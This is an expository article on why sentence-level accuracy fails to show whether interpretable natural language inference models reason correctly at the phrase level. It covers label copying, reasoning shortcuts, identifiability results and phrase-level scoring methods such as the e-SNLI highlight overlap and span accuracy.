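# Why sentence-level accuracy fails as a measure of reasoning in interpretable natural language inference models

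## What is natural language inference, and what makes a model of it interpretable?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is true, assuming that another (the premise) is true. A system picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples in their instructions to the people who wrote the data for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

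"Must" is looser here than in formal logic. The writers could draw on what they knew about the world, and both sentences had to describe the same scene. The same-scene requirement matters most for contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues point out that without an assumption like this, only broad universal claims could contradict each other. But if any two sentences are assumed to describe the same event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about lunch. They therefore tied each pair of sentences to a single photograph.

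### The datasets and the usual score

That work produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions from an existing collection. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels without seeing the photo.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 pairs that crowd workers wrote and labelled in much the same way. Its premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data.

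The third dataset, *e-SNLI* (2018), adds reasons for SNLI's labels. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues showed workers each pair with its label and had them highlight the words that mattered and write a short explanation. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. The team graded a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.62%.

Researchers usually judge an NLI system by its sentence accuracy, the share of premise-hypothesis pairs to which it gives the correct overall label. A label is correct if it matches the gold label, which in the SNLI test set is the label that at least three of five annotators chose. About 2% of the pairs labeled by five annotators had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their evaluation.

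A system that always gives the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI, and one of the best neural networks of 2017 scored 86.7%, according to Williams and colleagues. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, measured between 91.4% and 92.4% for four small off-the-shelf models, and *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) puts the best reported result at 94.7%. These recent scores exceed the 89.0% rate at which individual annotators agreed with the gold label, so there is little left to gain on this measure.

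Even a correct label gives a user little to inspect. Huang notes that when a model outputs "contradiction" for a long hypothesis, it is often impossible to tell which part of the hypothesis led to that label. Interpretable NLI models are meant to fix this by showing the smaller decisions they make before reaching the label.

### From phrases to a sentence label

The premise "Several men helping each other pull in a fishing net" and the hypothesis "There is one man holding the net" have the gold label contradiction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this pair in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* to show what a reasoning model should produce. The model should match corresponding phrases, label each matched pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and set aside any phrase without a counterpart.

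| Premise phrase | Hypothesis phrase | Phrase label |
|---|---|---|
| Several men | one man | contradiction |
| pull in a fishing net | holding the net | entailment |
| helping each other | none | unaligned |

Even here the labels depend on the conventions of the task. Strictly speaking, a group of several men includes one man, so the first row is a contradiction only if "one man" means exactly one and both sentences describe the same photo.

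An induction rule then computes the sentence label from the phrase labels:

1. If any phrase contradicts the premise, the sentence label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any phrase is neutral, the sentence label is neutral.
3. Otherwise, the sentence label is entailment.

In the example, the difference between "several men" and "one man" is enough to make the pair a contradiction. If the hypothesis were "There are men holding the net", the label would be entailment. Adding "at dawn" to that new hypothesis would make the label neutral, because the premise does not mention the time of day.

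The effect of an unaligned phrase such as "at dawn" depends on which sentence contains it. Wu and colleagues give the example that "People are shopping for fruit" does not entail "People are shopping for fruit in the market," but the reverse inference holds. Extra information in the hypothesis therefore tends to make a pair neutral, while extra information in the premise, such as "helping each other," usually doesn't prevent entailment. Under their version of the rule, an unaligned phrase can count as entailment or neutral but never as contradiction, because the other sentence has no corresponding phrase for it to contradict.

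Other research groups use essentially the same rule. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) applies it to stretches of the hypothesis. In its example, the hypothesis describes a man in a wetsuit who walks out of the water "carrying a surfboard." The premise supports everything except the surfboard, so the pair is neutral. Huang applies the rule to short single-fact statements. All of these systems divide the hypothesis. A system that divides the premise needs a different rule, because one premise fact may be enough to support the whole hypothesis.

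The rule is an approximation. "All animals are playing" entails "all cats are playing," but "animals" on its own does not entail "cats." The word "all" reverses the direction of the inference, and a rule that only counts phrase labels cannot represent this. Wu and colleagues treat the quantifier as part of the phrase, so the model compares "all animals" with "all cats." They also note that fewer than 5% of SNLI examples contain an explicit quantifier. The rule is therefore a reasonable fit for photo captions, but not necessarily for contracts or scientific claims.

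### Learning phrase labels from sentence labels

SNLI and MultiNLI provide only one label per sentence pair, so a model cannot learn phrase labels directly from them. The highlights in e-SNLI mark important words but do not state how a premise phrase relates to a hypothesis phrase, and for neutral pairs the workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Collecting phrase labels for half a million training pairs would be expensive, and Wu and colleagues found in a preliminary study that annotators new to the task agreed poorly with one another.

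Most developers therefore use weak supervision, training the phrase-level steps with sentence labels only. Wu and colleagues also favor this on principle, because they think a model that learns phrase labels from human annotation is simply learning a second task alongside the first.

For weak supervision to work, an error in the sentence label has to translate into a correction of the phrase labels. Hard yes-or-no rules do not allow this, because a small change in the model usually changes nothing in the output. The phrasal model gets around the problem with fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. For each phrase pair, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the three labels. Three formulas then stand in for the induction rule:

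- The entailment score is the geometric mean of the entailment probabilities of all pairs, including unaligned phrases. One low value pulls the whole score down.
- The contradiction score is the highest contradiction probability among the aligned pairs.
- The neutral score is the highest neutral probability among all pairs, multiplied by one minus the contradiction score.

Dividing each score by the sum of the three gives the probability of each sentence label.

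The fishing net example can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose the network gives "several men" and "one man" a contradiction probability of 0.9, and the two net phrases an entailment probability of 0.9, splitting the rest evenly in both cases. It gives "helping each other" 0.9 for entailment and 0.1 for neutral. The entailment score is the cube root of 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.34. The contradiction score is 0.9, and the neutral score is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of about 72% for contradiction, 27% for entailment and 1% for neutral. Training on the gold label then adjusts the phrase probabilities to raise the 72%.

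Some sentence labels reveal more about the phrases than others, and Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues build their training procedure on these differences. If the sentence label is entailment, every phrase must be entailment too. If it is neutral, at least one phrase is neutral and none contradicts the premise, but the label doesn't show which phrases are neutral. If it is contradiction, at least one phrase contradicts the premise and the others could have any label. In the fishing-net example, then, the training data don't show that the problem is the number of men rather than what they are doing to the net.

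### Four kinds of interpretable model

Models can display their reasoning in ways other than phrase labels. Some use natural logic, a system that derives entailment by relating words and phrases directly, without translating them into formal logic. The model in *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) assigns one of seven relations to each pair of matched words and chains these into a relation between the sentences. Models that label aligned phrases, like that of Wu and colleagues, instead use the three ordinary NLI labels and an induction rule. *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) defines atomic inference as a method in which the model makes a separate, definite decision on each part of the input, without access to the other parts, and fixed rules turn those decisions into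 the sentence label. Other models write an explanation in ordinary language, either before or after choosing a label, and Camburu and colleagues built early versions of both.

In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) adapt the atomic approach so that each decision points to a passage in the premise. Their motivation is the familiar one that accurate NLI models are often opaque.

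### What "sound reasoning" can mean

People who praise a model's reasoning may have any of three properties in mind.

The reasoning a model displays can be judged on correctness, plausibility and faithfulness. Correctness means that the steps hold, for example that "several men" contradicts "one man" under the conventions of the task. Plausibility is how well the reasoning agrees with what people consider a good reason. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

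Correctness and plausibility are closely related in NLI because human judgment is the standard for both, but they can differ. In one e-SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck, and the explanation supporting it is that he is leaning over the truck. Most readers would accept this, although a person can lean over a truck without touching it.

Both of these differ much more from faithfulness. An opaque network could label the fishing-net pair as a contradiction, and a second network, trained on human annotations, could then print the table of phrases above. Every row would be correct and most people would find the table persuasive, but it would have played no part in the answer. Another model could wrongly label "several men" and "one man" as an entailment and, by following the induction rule, give the wrong sentence label. Its display would be incorrect but faithful, and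 far more useful to a developer looking for the bug.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats helping users as a separate quality, called utility. Jacovi and Goldberg show why it is separate with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how it works.

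Comparing a model's phrase labels with human ones is a reasonable check on correctness, but it cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgments and gold labels should play no role in testing for faithfulness, because a good test has to work for a model's mistakes too. They also argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim still needs checking. An induction rule guarantees that the sentence label follows from the phrase labels, but not that each phrase label came from the phrases shown next to it. Because no explanation is likely to be perfectly faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure the degree of faithfulness than pass or fail a method outright.

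Sentence accuracy measures none of the three properties directly, but for years it was the main evidence that designers of interpretable NLI models offered. Wu and colleagues objected that earlier studies had supported their "alleged interpretable models" inadequately, with either sentence accuracy or a few case studies. This criticism is a little too sweeping, since Feng and colleagues, whom they cite as an example, had also analyzed how well their model combined relations at intermediate steps, and Camburu and colleagues had graded 100 test explanations by hand for each of their models. But the practice has continued. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) convert both sentences into graphs of simple facts and classify the pair from the graphs alone, with 89.7% accuracy on SNLI. They acknowledge that they evaluated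 the quality of the graphs only indirectly, through NLI benchmarks.

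## How can a correct sentence label come from wrong phrase decisions?

The form of the induction rule limits what sentence accuracy can show:

1. Under the rule, different sets of phrase labels can produce the same sentence label.
2. Sentence accuracy depends only on the sentence label.
3. Sentence accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a model with correct phrase labels from one with wrong phrase labels if both arrive at the same sentence labels.

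A bigger or harder test set doesn't solve this problem if researchers score only the final label. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models go wrong in this way. Wu and colleagues report that at least one published model, the natural logic system of Feng and colleagues, failed to reason meaningfully.

### Counting the possible phrase labels

A model that labels each of K phrases as entailment, neutral or contradiction can do so in 3^K ways. Only one of these, in which every phrase is labelled entailment, makes the sentence label entailment. The sentence is neutral in the 2^K − 1 combinations that have at least one neutral phrase and no contradiction. The other 3^K − 2^K combinations contain a contradiction, so the sentence is labelled contradiction. The table gives the results.

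| Phrases | Ways to get entailment | Ways to get neutral | Ways to get contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 65 | 81 |
| 6 | 1 | 63 | 665 | 729 |

With four phrases, a correct contradiction label rules out only 16 of the 81 possible combinations of phrase labels. A model that labeled the four phrases at random would predict contradiction 80% of the time.

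For the two aligned pairs in the fishing-net example, five of the nine possible combinations give the correct sentence label, contradiction:

| Several men / one man | Pull in a fishing net / holding the net | Correct phrase labels |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 2 of 2 |
| contradiction | neutral | 1 of 2 |
| contradiction | contradiction | 1 of 2 |
| entailment | contradiction | 0 of 2 |
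| neutral | contradiction | 0 of 2 |

In the last two rows, the model labels the sentence correctly and every phrase incorrectly. This can happen for any neutral or contradictory pair in which at least one phrase's correct label differs from the sentence's, because the model can still get the sentence label right by putting the decisive label on the wrong phrase.

Entailment is the exception, since only one combination of phrase labels produces it. Even then, the model may have matched the wrong phrases. It could compare "several men" with "holding the net," label that pair as entailment, and still predict the correct sentence label.

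The exception also depends on applying the rule strictly, and the fuzzy formulas that Wu and colleagues use are more permissive. Suppose one phrase pair has probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.45 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, and a second pair has 0.98 for entailment and 0.01 for each of the other labels. The formulas then give the sentence pair a 54% probability of entailment, so a user would see it labeled as entailment even though its first phrase pair is labeled as neutral.

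### Making any classifier look interpretable

A simple procedure turns an opaque classifier into a model that displays phrase labels and has exactly the same accuracy. It runs the classifier on the whole sentence pair, splits the sentences into phrases, and gives every phrase the label the classifier chose. When all the phrase labels are the same, the induction rule returns that label, so the final sentence label is always the classifier's.

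This is label copying, which works for every classifier and every test set, so no level of sentence accuracy can rule it out. For the fishing-net pair, the resulting display would show pulling in a fishing net as contradicting holding the net.

Some models restrict which labels a phrase can have, but this doesn't necessarily prevent label copying. In the model of Wu and colleagues, for example, an unaligned phrase can never count as a contradiction. Label copying can mark such phrases neutral, because one contradiction among the aligned phrases is enough to label the whole sentence pair a contradiction. Barring ties, their alignment method always produces at least one aligned pair, since the two most similar phrases across the sentences are each other's closest match.

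Feng and colleagues describe a less conspicuous variant in a footnote. In an extreme case, their model could make the relation for the first word pair agree with the sentence label and ignore all later pairs. The same method works with phrase labels if the first phrase gets the sentence label and all the others get entailment.

This variant's output can look much more convincing than label copying because it singles out one phrase as the reason for the answer. It would even be correct for the fishing-net pair, since the number of men happens to come first. But if the hypothesis were "Several men are asleep," the model would label "several men" as contradicting "several men," an error that a few well-chosen examples would not expose.

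Feng and colleagues added constraints to reduce this risk. Their model must treat identical aligned words as equivalent, and it cannot use two of the seven natural logic relations. It also uses the same parameters for "cat" entailing "animal" as for the reverse relation. One of their examples compares "All animals outside are eating" with "All cats outside are playing." With seven possible relations for each of the five word pairs, there are 16,807 combinations. Fixing three pairs as identical and allowing five relations for each of the other two leaves 25 (a calculation from their constraints). The model still has to choose among these 25 without any labels for individual words.

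### Can one phrase predictor get away with this across a whole dataset?

One objection is that the same phrase predictor has to handle hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, so a phrase label that helps produce the correct sentence label for one pair may cause an error in another. Perhaps the dataset as a whole determines the phrase labels, even though no single example does.

This can work if the predictor sees only the two phrases it is comparing. Consider three training examples with the premise "Two dogs are running":

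- "Animals are running" is an entailment, so "two dogs" must entail "animals."
- "Animals are sleeping" is a contradiction. Because "two dogs" entails "animals," the contradiction has to be between "running" and "sleeping."
- "Animals are running after a ball" is neutral. The only new phrase is "after a ball," so that phrase must be neutral.

Label copying fails on these examples. It would require labeling "two dogs" and "animals" as entailment in the first, contradiction in the second and neutral in the third, but a predictor given only those phrases must output the same label each time.

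A model can learn correct phrase labels from sentence labels only if the data contain the right combinations of phrase pairs. If two pairs always occur together, in sentences labeled contradiction, the labels don't show which pair is responsible. If a neutral pair only appears alongside contradictions, the model could give it any label and still get the sentence right.

The argument fails if the predictor also receives information about the rest of the sentence. The model of Wu and colleagues gives each phrase local features, which come from the phrase alone, and global features, which come from processing the whole sentence and averaging the results for the words in the phrase. The global features of "two dogs" and "animals" therefore differ across the three examples. In principle, the predictor can work out the sentence label from these features and assign it to every phrase. The design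 does not prevent this, but only experiments can show how much information about the sentence remains after averaging. Wu and colleagues say that local features force the model to reason "in a serious manner," while global features are important for predicting the sentence label. The model of Feng and colleagues has the same weakness, because its representation of each word also includes the word's context.

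People also need context to judge whether one phrase entails another. "A bat" entails "an animal" in a sentence about a cave, but not in one about a baseball game. If a developer hides the context to prevent label copying, the model will therefore get some phrases wrong.

Training may also encourage label copying. In the previous section's worked example, the correct sentence label, contradiction, had a probability of 72%. If "pull in a fishing net" and "holding the net" are instead given a 90% probability of contradiction rather than entailment, the probability of the correct sentence label rises to 86% under the same formulas. It rises because a confident entailment anywhere in the sentence pair raises the entailment score, which competes with contradiction. Since training rewards a higher probability for the gold label, it favors the worse phrase labels in this example. The advantage disappears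 only as the model becomes completely certain, or if the mistake causes enough errors in other sentences.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, have studied a more general form of this problem. In many of their systems, a neural network extracts *concepts* from an input, and a fixed rule then computes a label from them. A phrase-based NLI model fits this description if we treat the phrase labels as the concepts and the induction rule as the fixed rule.

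A reasoning shortcut is a set of wrong intermediate decisions that still yields correct final labels under the model's own rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a shortcut as concept predictions that achieve the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differ from the true concepts. The likelihood condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. More training can correct an ordinary error because the error worsens the model's fit to the labels, but a model that has learned a shortcut already fits them as well as any model can.

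The standard illustration is a network that learns to read handwritten digits with only their sum as the label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set with just two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network could learn to read all four digits correctly, but it would also get both sums right if it read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes the ambiguity, because the first fixes the value of 5 and the values of the other digits then follow from the remaining sums.

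Another of their examples is closer to NLI. A self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should, so even a complete set of training examples would not expose the mistake. The rule for contradiction has the same form, since any one contradictory phrase is enough. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule, for example in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency. Similarly, an editor who used an NLI model's phrase labels to decide which part of a false statement to correct could change the wrong part.

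In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derive a formula for the number of ways a network can map true concepts to predicted ones and still get every label right. The formula assumes that the network can learn any mapping and that the training data cover every combination of concepts without errors. If a label fits n combinations, the network can map each one to any of the n, which gives n^n possibilities. Multiplying these numbers over all the labels gives the total. The paper states the result for yes-or-no concepts, but the same counting works with three phrase labels.

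For an NLI model with two phrases, the published formula gives 1^1 × 3^3 × 5^5, or 84,375, mappings that always produce the correct sentence label. Only one of them also gets the phrases right in every case. With four phrases, the formula gives a total with 136 digits. These are mappings a model could learn, and the formula doesn't measure how often a model learns them.

Only the correct one of the 84,375 mappings remains if the model has to judge each phrase separately, so that the label it displays for a phrase can depend only on that phrase's true label. A pair with only entailments then forces the model to label entailment correctly. A pair with one neutral phrase and otherwise only entailments does the same for neutral, and a pair with one contradiction does the same for contradiction. This too is a calculation for the induction rule, and it assumes that the training data include such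 pairs.

### Experiments with digits and driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts in practice by training three types of neuro-symbolic model on digit addition and a three-bit logic task. The training data contained every possible combination of concepts. They kept only runs that fit the labels almost perfectly, 30 for each type of model. Between 83% and 100% of these runs learned a shortcut on digit addition, and all of them did on the logic task. After the researchers changed the models so that each concept depended only on its own part of the input, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

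Separate decisions were not enough when the data had gaps. In another experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Each model still read every digit separately. Two of the three models scored above 98 out of 100 on the sums, and the third scored 85, but none scored above 0.3 on the digits themselves. (The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds.)

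The group also tested a model on real driving scenes, where it had to choose actions based on 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Trained on actions alone, the model scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to the training data raised its concept score to 60.5 but lowered its action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by action score would have picked the one with the lower concept score.

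These results show that shortcuts are easy to learn, but the rates don't apply to NLI, because adding digits is a different task from comparing phrases and modern NLI models start from networks that have already learned a lot about language. That knowledge could help a model learn sensible phrase labels, but it could also make label copying easier, since such a network is good at classifying whole sentences.

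### When do labels determine the concepts?

A concept is *identifiable* from the labels if every model that fits the labels perfectly also gets the concept right. The overview by Marconato and colleagues collects the main theorems, none of which was proved specifically for NLI.

Even with infinite data, concepts are not identifiable if different combinations of concepts give the same label and the network can learn any mapping. The overview also describes a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024) that a model can have no label error while its concept error, measured by the probability it gives to the true concepts, grows without limit.

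Both proofs assume that the true concepts fully determine the label. This is only approximately true in NLI, because annotators disagree and the induction rule can't handle every sentence. The discrepancy matters little for the negative conclusion, because label copying shows the same thing for NLI directly, without assumptions about the data.

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) proves that a single classifier can learn to label individual items from only the labels of groups of M items, if groups made up entirely of one type always get a different group label from groups made up entirely of another. The induction rule meets this condition because all entailments, all neutrals and all contradictions give three different sentence labels.

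Suppose a classifier mistakes a fraction r of contradictory phrases for neutral ones. It will mislabel a sentence pair with M contradictory phrases only if it misses all of them, which happens with probability r^M if the errors are independent. Phrase errors therefore reduce sentence accuracy only slightly.

Wang and colleagues accordingly prove that the error rate on individual items is at most proportional to the Mth root of the error rate on groups, as the latter approaches zero. For NLI this is a weak guarantee. The best reported accuracy on SNLI, 94.7%, corresponds to an error rate of 5.3%. With four phrases, and leaving out the unknown constant in the theorem, the bound on phrase errors would be 48%. To bring it down to 5%, a model could make only about six errors per million sentence pairs. (Both figures are calculations from the published bound.)

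Wang and colleagues also prove a much stronger guarantee for rules in which changing one particular item always changes the result, as in addition. The induction rule doesn't qualify, because once one phrase is a contradiction, changing another often doesn't change the result.

The weak bound describes the worst case, and learning can work much better in practice. In experiments with handwritten digits and known weighted sums, Wang and colleagues report more than 98% accuracy on individual digits, even with ten digits per sum. But their theorem assumes that the items in a group are independent, and phrases in a sentence are not. Pairs with exactly one contradictory phrase make errors easier to detect than the theorem implies, while phrases that always appear together make them harder to detect. The theorem also covers only classifiers that process one item at a time, which excludes models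 with global features.

### What newer work adds

So far the rule has been fixed. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine models that learn both the concepts and the rule. These models can get both wrong in ways that cancel out. In one example, a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can get every training example right by replacing each digit with 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second number from the first. This method fails when an even digit is followed by an odd one. The problem matters for the model of Feng and colleagues because a trained network helps to combine its word relations.

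Bortolotti and colleagues also give conditions under which a model must learn the intended concepts and rule, apart from differences in order and naming. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when several remedies for shortcuts were combined.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) check a task for shortcuts before training a model on it, by testing whether the task's constraints have exactly one solution. In a small example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. There are eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task can have shortcuts even if no two of its concepts can trade places, so testing for such swaps is not enough.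 Their algorithm finds shortcuts by searching all solutions. They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Most of their analysis assumes that outputs and concepts correspond one to one. This suits a puzzle with four digits, but in NLI many thousands of phrase pairs share three labels. A developer would also need to write out the constraints, which is hard for a model that reads free text.

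If sentence labels are not enough, adding a few concept labels may solve the problem. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave their model one labeled image of each concept, along with altered copies of it. Its accuracy on individual digits was 96% on an addition task and 99% on small Sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for an earlier method that had no such examples.

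So few examples may not work for phrase labels. The method relies on images of the same concept resembling one another, as two handwritten sevens usually do. The pair "several men" and "one man" has little in common with the pair "running" and "sleeping," except that both are contradictions.

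## How can phrase-level reasoning be scored?

Researchers have to compare a model's phrase labels with a human analysis of the same sentences to check whether the labels are right. They have done this for NLI in three main ways, some of which can detect more errors than others. Any such measure should at least penalize label copying, because copying leaves sentence accuracy unchanged.

### Comparing phrase labels word by word

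Wu and colleagues had three researchers from their lab annotate 100 randomly chosen SNLI pairs. The researchers could see each pair's sentence label. They matched corresponding phrases, labeled each match as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and marked phrases without a counterpart as unaligned, until they had covered every phrase.

A model gets a separate score in each of five categories: the three labels, unaligned premise phrases and unaligned hypothesis phrases. The entailment score works as follows:

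1. Take the premise words that the model put in entailment phrases. Precision is the share of these words that the annotator also put there. Recall is the share of the annotator's entailment words that the model found.
2. Calculate precision and recall for the hypothesis in the same way.
3. Take the geometric mean of the two precisions (the square root of their product), which gives P. The geometric mean of the two recalls gives R.
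4. Combine them into an F-score, 2PR / (P + R).

One of their examples pairs the premise "A kid in red is playing in a garden" with the hypothesis "A child in red is watching TV in the bedroom." The annotated entailment is between "a kid in red" and "a child in red." Suppose a model instead matches "a kid" with "a child in red is." In the premise, both selected words are correct, but they are only two of the four annotated words, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. In the hypothesis, four of the five selected words are correct and no annotated word is missing, so precision is 0.8 and recall is 1. P is the geometric mean of the two precisions, about 0.89, and R is the geometric mean of the two recalls, about 0.71, which gives an F-score of about 0.79.

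The method compares word positions rather than the words themselves. A model that labels "in a garden" and "in the bedroom" as entailment gets no credit for the word "in," although "in" also appears in the annotated phrases at other positions. If the model matches "a kid in red" with "watching TV," its premise words are all correct but its hypothesis words are all wrong, so the geometric mean of the premise and hypothesis scores is zero for that pair of sentences. Splitting "a kid in red" into "a kid" and "in red" does not change the score, because the positions stay the same.

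These safeguards have gaps. Wu and colleagues calculate precision and recall over all sentences in a dataset together, so a model can earn credit for premise words in one sentence and hypothesis words in another. The score also doesn't depend on which premise phrase the model matched with which hypothesis phrase. If the fishing-net hypothesis were "There are men holding the net," a model could match "several men" with "holding the net" and "pull in a fishing net" with "men," label both pairs as entailment, and still get a perfect entailment score.

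Label copying lowers the F-scores. For the original fishing-net pair, where copying labels both aligned phrase pairs as contradiction, contradiction recall is perfect, but precision is 2/7 in the premise and 2/5 in the hypothesis, which gives an F-score of 0.51. The entailment score is zero because the model labels none of the entailment words as entailment. These figures are calculated from the published formulas. On a pair whose sentence label is entailment, copying lowers the scores little or not at all, since every aligned phrase should have that label.

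Wu and colleagues also trained a model that comes close to label copying, using the sentence label as the training label for every phrase. Its geometric mean over the five categories was 50.2 out of 100, compared with 70.1 for human annotators scored against one another. These averages understate the difference because they include the two unaligned categories, which depend only on how a model matches phrases, not on the labels it assigns. Without those categories, the averages are 43.1 and 69.2 (calculated from the published scores).

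The overall geometric mean is also zero whenever any category scores zero. This happened to the 2020 natural logic model of Feng, Zheng and colleagues, which cannot leave a hypothesis word unaligned. The five separate scores are more informative than their average.

### Overlap with highlighted words

The e-SNLI highlights are a much larger reference set, but they contain no phrase labels. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) used them to evaluate methods that pick out the words behind a classifier's decision. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) then proposed standard scores for comparing a model's rationales with human ones across seven datasets, including e-SNLI.

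One score for phrase-level reasoning is intersection over union (IOU), which comes from computer vision. It divides the number of words that both the model and a person selected by the number that at least one of them selected. Individual phrases count as a match if their IOU exceeds 0.5, and an F-score is then calculated from the matches.

A model that labels phrases doesn't necessarily output a rationale, so researchers need a rule for deriving one. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, use a model that processes the hypothesis phrase by phrase and updates its result after each one. A phrase is part of the rationale if it changed the result and the new result agrees with the final label. In one of their examples, the premise mentions a fountain and the hypothesis is that a biker rides next to the ocean.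 The result is still entailment after "a biker rides" and "next to," but changes to contradiction at "the ocean," so "the ocean" is the rationale.

If a person had highlighted only "ocean" and the model "the ocean," they would share one word out of two, for an IOU of exactly 0.5. Feng and colleagues count 0.5 as a match, but the rule that DeYoung and colleagues describe requires more than 0.5, so with phrases this short, a single "the" can determine whether the model gets credit.

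Label copying usually lowers this score too, because it makes every phrase look like a reason for the label. If the rationale includes all seven words of a hypothesis and a person highlighted one, the IOU is 0.14. But if the person highlighted four, the IOU is 0.57, which counts as a match. Copying is therefore hardest to detect when the hypothesis is short or the person highlighted a lot of it.

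In the subtler variant, the first phrase gets the decisive label and the rest get entailment, so the rationale is short but often in the wrong place. Feng and colleagues tested a version of their model that usually put the decisive label on the first phrase, and its IOU was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the intended version. They also asked three graduate students to judge rationales for 100 test pairs. A rationale passed if it was enough to justify the label and did not include the whole hypothesis, which excludes plain label copying.

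Overlap doesn't measure how the model related the highlighted words to the premise. A model that selected "the ocean" after comparing it with the biker instead of the fountain would get the same score. DeYoung and colleagues stress that overlap can't establish faithfulness either.

The highlights are often incomplete. Camburu and colleagues told workers to focus on the less obvious elements. Workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise for entailment pairs, but they needed to give only one reason for neutral and contradictory pairs. If a hypothesis contradicts the premise twice and the worker highlighted one contradiction, a model that finds both loses precision. Even for entailment, workers often gave only one of the required reasons. In the sample that Camburu and colleagues graded, the error rate of the written explanations was 19.55% for entailment,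 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions.

### Checking the span that contains the reason

Stacey and colleagues combine the highlights with the sentence label to calculate what they call span accuracy. A span is a stretch of the hypothesis, such as "carrying a surfboard" in their example of the man in a wetsuit. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep only human rationales that form one continuous stretch of the hypothesis.
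2. Find every model span that contains the whole rationale.
3. Count the model's label for that span as correct if it equals the gold label of the sentence pair.

In the wetsuit example, the sentence label is neutral. If a person highlighted "surfboard," the test checks whether the model labeled "carrying a surfboard" and any longer span that includes it as neutral. It doesn't check "a man" or "in a wetsuit," so a model could label those as neutral too without lowering its score.

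A model that copies its sentence label onto every span therefore passes this test whenever that label is right. The test compares each checked span's label with the gold sentence label, so this model's span accuracy is its sentence accuracy on a subset of the data. Stacey and colleagues report 90.33% sentence accuracy and 84.75% span accuracy for their model. If the checked pairs are about as difficult as the rest, a label-copying model with the same sentence accuracy would reach about 90% span accuracy and rank above their model, which judges the spans themselves.

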